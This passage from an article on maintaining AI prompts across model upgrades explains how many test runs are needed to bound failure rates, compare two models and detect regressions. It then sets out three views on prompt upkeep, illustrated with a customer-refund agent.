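Now suppose the new model passes all 300 runs. If its true failure rate were p and the runs were independent, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 5% gives

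$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 1\%.$$

If a prompt passes 300 test runs without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. When no runs fail, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan want success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised high-stakes work, which would require between 3,000 and 300,000 runs without a failure to confirm at the same confidence level.

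The runs are not independent, however, because five repeats of one message have a lot in common. If a model always passes or always fails each case, the 300 runs contain only 12 independent results, and the limit rises from 1% to 22%. If results also depend on the wording, there are 60 independent results, and the limit is about 5%. Adding new cases is therefore much more useful than adding repeats. The limit also applies only to customers like those in the test cases.

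Comparing two good models takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each model needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent runs. For rates of 2% and 1%, this comes to about 2,300 per model. With 300 runs each, the developer would expect six failures against three, which could easily be chance. Yet for a shop with 10,000 refund requests a month, the difference is 100 customers.

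Testing both models on the same cases can reduce the number of runs needed. If the better model fails only on cases where the other also fails, about 800 paired runs are enough. But upgrades often break cases that used to work, so a developer can't count on this reduction.

A test of a few hundred runs is poor at ranking two models that both work well, but it is good at finding a serious regression on one case. Suppose a test case about a late parcel passes all 25 runs on the old model and only 15 of 25 on the new one. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand such comparisons.

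### What each view recommends

Someone who holds the shrinking-errors view would use each upgrade to delete text from the prompt. Cherny's practice of clearing out custom instructions every six months is the most extreme example. A supporter of the lagging-reliability view would instead test the prompt repeatedly and with different wordings, and would use code to enforce the limits that would be most harmful to break, so that they hold even when the model makes a mistake. Someone who holds the specification view would look for gaps and contradictions in the prompt. As an easy first step, Anthropic suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task and seeing whether they could follow it.

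All three lead to some of the same habits. The prompt should state the goal and any facts the model can't work out, such as when the 30 days begin. The developer should run the old prompt on the new model before editing it, keep the test cases for the next upgrade, and require approval for irreversible actions.

Advice conflicts on what to do with an old rule that seems to have no effect. Suppose a rule against refunds on gift cards prevents one failure in every 500 conversations. If the developer deletes it and runs 300 ordinary conversations, there is about a 55% chance that the test will show no failures and the deletion will look safe. Thirty conversations in which customers ask for refunds on gift cards would test the rule far better.
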